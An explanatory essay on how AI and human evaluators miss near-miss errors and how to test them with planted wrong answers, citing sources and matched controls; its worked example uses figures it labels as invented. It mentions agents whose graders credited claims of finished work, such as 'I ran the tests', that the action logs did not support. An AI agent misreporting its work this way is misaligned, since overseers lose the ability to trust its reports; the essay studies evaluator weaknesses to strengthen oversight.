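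The main drawback is that a good argument for a wrong answer can make an evaluator reject a correct one, as happened in experiments by Kenton and colleagues. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) also cites research in which debate between models amplified biases in their judgments, including a tendency to follow the majority.

A second answer can also mislead when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that when judges checked news summaries against the original article, adding another correct summary removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided, probably because the judges treated harmless differences between the summaries as errors. A reference answer did help on questions with a single answer. Rival answers are therefore best suited to questions with at most one right answer.

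Linking claims to sources lets an evaluator check what a fluent answer leaves out. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its passages did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it could also see the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

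The same applies to claims about work done. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, identified 143 cases in which a grader gave credit that the record of the agent's actions did not support. Often the grader had mistaken plausible text for a completed task. Linking a claim such as "I ran the tests" to the log of the run would help prevent that mistake.

Judges also make fewer false complaints when they have to cite evidence. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required a citation for each complaint, which lowered false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. However, the citations must lead to the right document. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Surrounding the true source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors that judges found by only 2 to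 5 points. The last two tests aren't a matched comparison of near-misses and noise, because they measured different things and only the near-miss test replaced the source.

Evaluators may not need much text. Judges who saw only the 11% of the source closest to the claims still found 98% as many errors as those who saw all of it. But selecting text by closeness to the claim could again give evaluators misleading near-miss evidence. The text closest to "Lincoln was born on 1 August 1843" comes from the passage about Robert, and a short enough excerpt would leave out his first name. It therefore seems wise to include at least the full sentence, the sentences around it and the document's title. This adds reading and doesn't protect against a source that is itself false.

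Asking what would rule an answer out directs attention to the details that distinguish a near-miss. Before seeing the proposed date, an evaluator could write down that the evidence must be about Abraham rather than a relative, and about his birth rather than some other event. In experiments by Kamas and colleagues, people caught more altered questions after being reminded of a feature that distinguished the two names. In a related test, Kumar and colleagues stated the requirements an answer had to meet. This reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, but only the source improved the detection of real errors.

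So there is reasonable support for making the criteria explicit, but no one has directly tested whether evaluators catch more near-misses when they look for disqualifying details. A list of criteria can also omit the detail that matters, and searching for faults may make evaluators suspicious of correct answers, as the hard-to-read font did in Song and Schwarz's experiments.

An evaluator could decide whether each passage concerns the right person and event before seeing the proposed answer. It would then have less reason to read support into the passage. Judging relevance first would also separate two tasks that may interfere with each other, as checking questions and answering them seemed to in another of Kamas and colleagues' experiments.

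The system should then remove the irrelevant passages rather than just label them, because models in the MisleadQA experiments sometimes followed passages they had recognised as inapplicable. As with the gate, if the system removes the gold passage, the evaluator may reject a correct answer. Removal also requires an extra judgment for every passage. For important decisions, a second evaluator could review the discarded passages, though it may make the same mistakes as the first if both come from the same model family.

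An organisation should check that an evaluator's complaints are accurate before letting a system act on them. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers to comply with a set of instructions. Its first answers met 84% of the requirements, but after revisions based on comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met 70%. Telling the system to revise without giving it comments raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it a list of the real faults raised it to 90%.

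### Why obvious errors make a poor test

An organisation can test these measures by planting errors and counting how many its evaluators catch, but the result depends heavily on which errors it plants. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between a correct explanation and a flawed one. GPT-4o wrote the flawed versions by inventing a fact, reversing the logic, overstating a claim or omitting a qualification. A separate check rated how subtle each error was, and GPT-4o rewrote the obvious ones up to three times.

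Even so, most of the judges scored above 90% on most parts of the full test. A set of 245 harder items exposed their weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on these items (89.7%) but chose correctly on only 59.2% of those with an omission. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower overall (80.5%) but did better on omissions (70.5%).

The researchers had picked these items because at least one judge got them wrong, and that selection itself lowers scores. So they also used 139 items that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made harder without reference to the judges' mistakes. On those items, the two judges best at noticing omissions ranked among the bottom three overall. An evaluator's average score across many kinds of error is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch a particular kind of near-miss.

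An evaluator can also reach a correct verdict without finding the error, since guessing between two options succeeds half the time. When a judge's verdict was correct, Li and colleagues had another model check whether the judge's explanation identified the real problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations did so 83.3% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's did so only 44.4% of the time. A test should therefore require evaluators to name the error.

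A test for graders needs planted near-misses, even if it already includes random text. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), completely irrelevant information barely changed most models' performance when they judged whether requests and responses were safe. A grader could easily pass a test that adds only random text and still accept a near-miss such as Robert Lincoln's birthday.

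### A small test with numbers

The design below combines planted near-misses with matched random controls and correct answers. Its parts resemble published tests, but the combination is a suggestion and the results are invented.

A test set can start with 200 questions that each have one trusted answer and a gold passage. Each question also needs a plausible wrong answer, a near-miss passage that seems to support it, and an unrelated passage of the same length. This gives four files per question, each containing the question, the gold passage, one of the other two passages, and one of the two answers as the proposed answer.

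| Proposed answer | Other passage | Correct verdict | Errors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Near-miss | Reject | 60 |
| Wrong | Unrelated | Reject | 16 |
| Right | Near-miss | Accept | 24 |
| Right | Unrelated | Accept | 12 |

The files with right answers are essential because without them, an evaluator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, or every file that contains a near-miss. They also show whether a new safeguard catches more errors only because it makes the evaluator more suspicious.

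In this example, the evaluator accepts 30% of wrong answers when shown a near-miss passage and 8% when shown an unrelated one. The wrong answers, gold passages and lengths are the same in both cases, so the 22-percentage-point difference comes from the content of the other passage.

To estimate the uncertainty, compare the two verdicts on each question. Suppose the evaluator accepts the wrong answer only with the near-miss on 50 questions, only with the unrelated passage on 6, and in both files on 10. The standard error of the difference is

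√(50 + 6 − (50 − 6)²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 29 points. Luo and colleagues also compared results question by question, because the effects they were studying amounted to only a few points. An effect of 3 points would require a larger test. If the two verdicts differed on a tenth of the questions, about 860 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

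Near-misses have not merely made the evaluator more lenient, because it also accepts fewer right answers with them, 88% instead of 94%. Its sensitivity is

d′ = z(0.94) − z(0.08) ≈ 3.0

with unrelated passages, and

d′ = z(0.88) − z(0.30) ≈ 1.7

with near-misses, so its judgment really is worse.

The evaluator's accuracy is 93% on the files with unrelated passages and 79% on those with near-misses. Suppose the system being checked produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and near-misses support 80 of the wrong ones. Based on a test that used only unrelated passages, we would expect the evaluator to approve 8 wrong answers. But it approves 30% of wrong answers supported by near-misses and 8% of the others, so the expected number is 80 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.08, or about 26.

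A model can judge all four files in separate sessions, but a person who has seen one version will remember the question, so each person should judge only one. Someone who didn't write the near-miss should confirm that it doesn't support the wrong answer. When evaluators choose between two outputs, they should see each pair in both orders. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses both orders to test whether judges prefer a research agent's verified work to versions that contain failures.

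The planted errors should also resemble the system's real errors. The best source is probably the system's own past mistakes, supplemented with errors from a model other than the grader. When Li and colleagues repeated part of their test with errors from a second model, the judges' scores changed but their ranking stayed much the same in most of the conditions compared. A test like this is therefore more reliable for choosing between two evaluators, or between two ways of presenting the evidence, than for predicting how many wrong answers an evaluator will accept.
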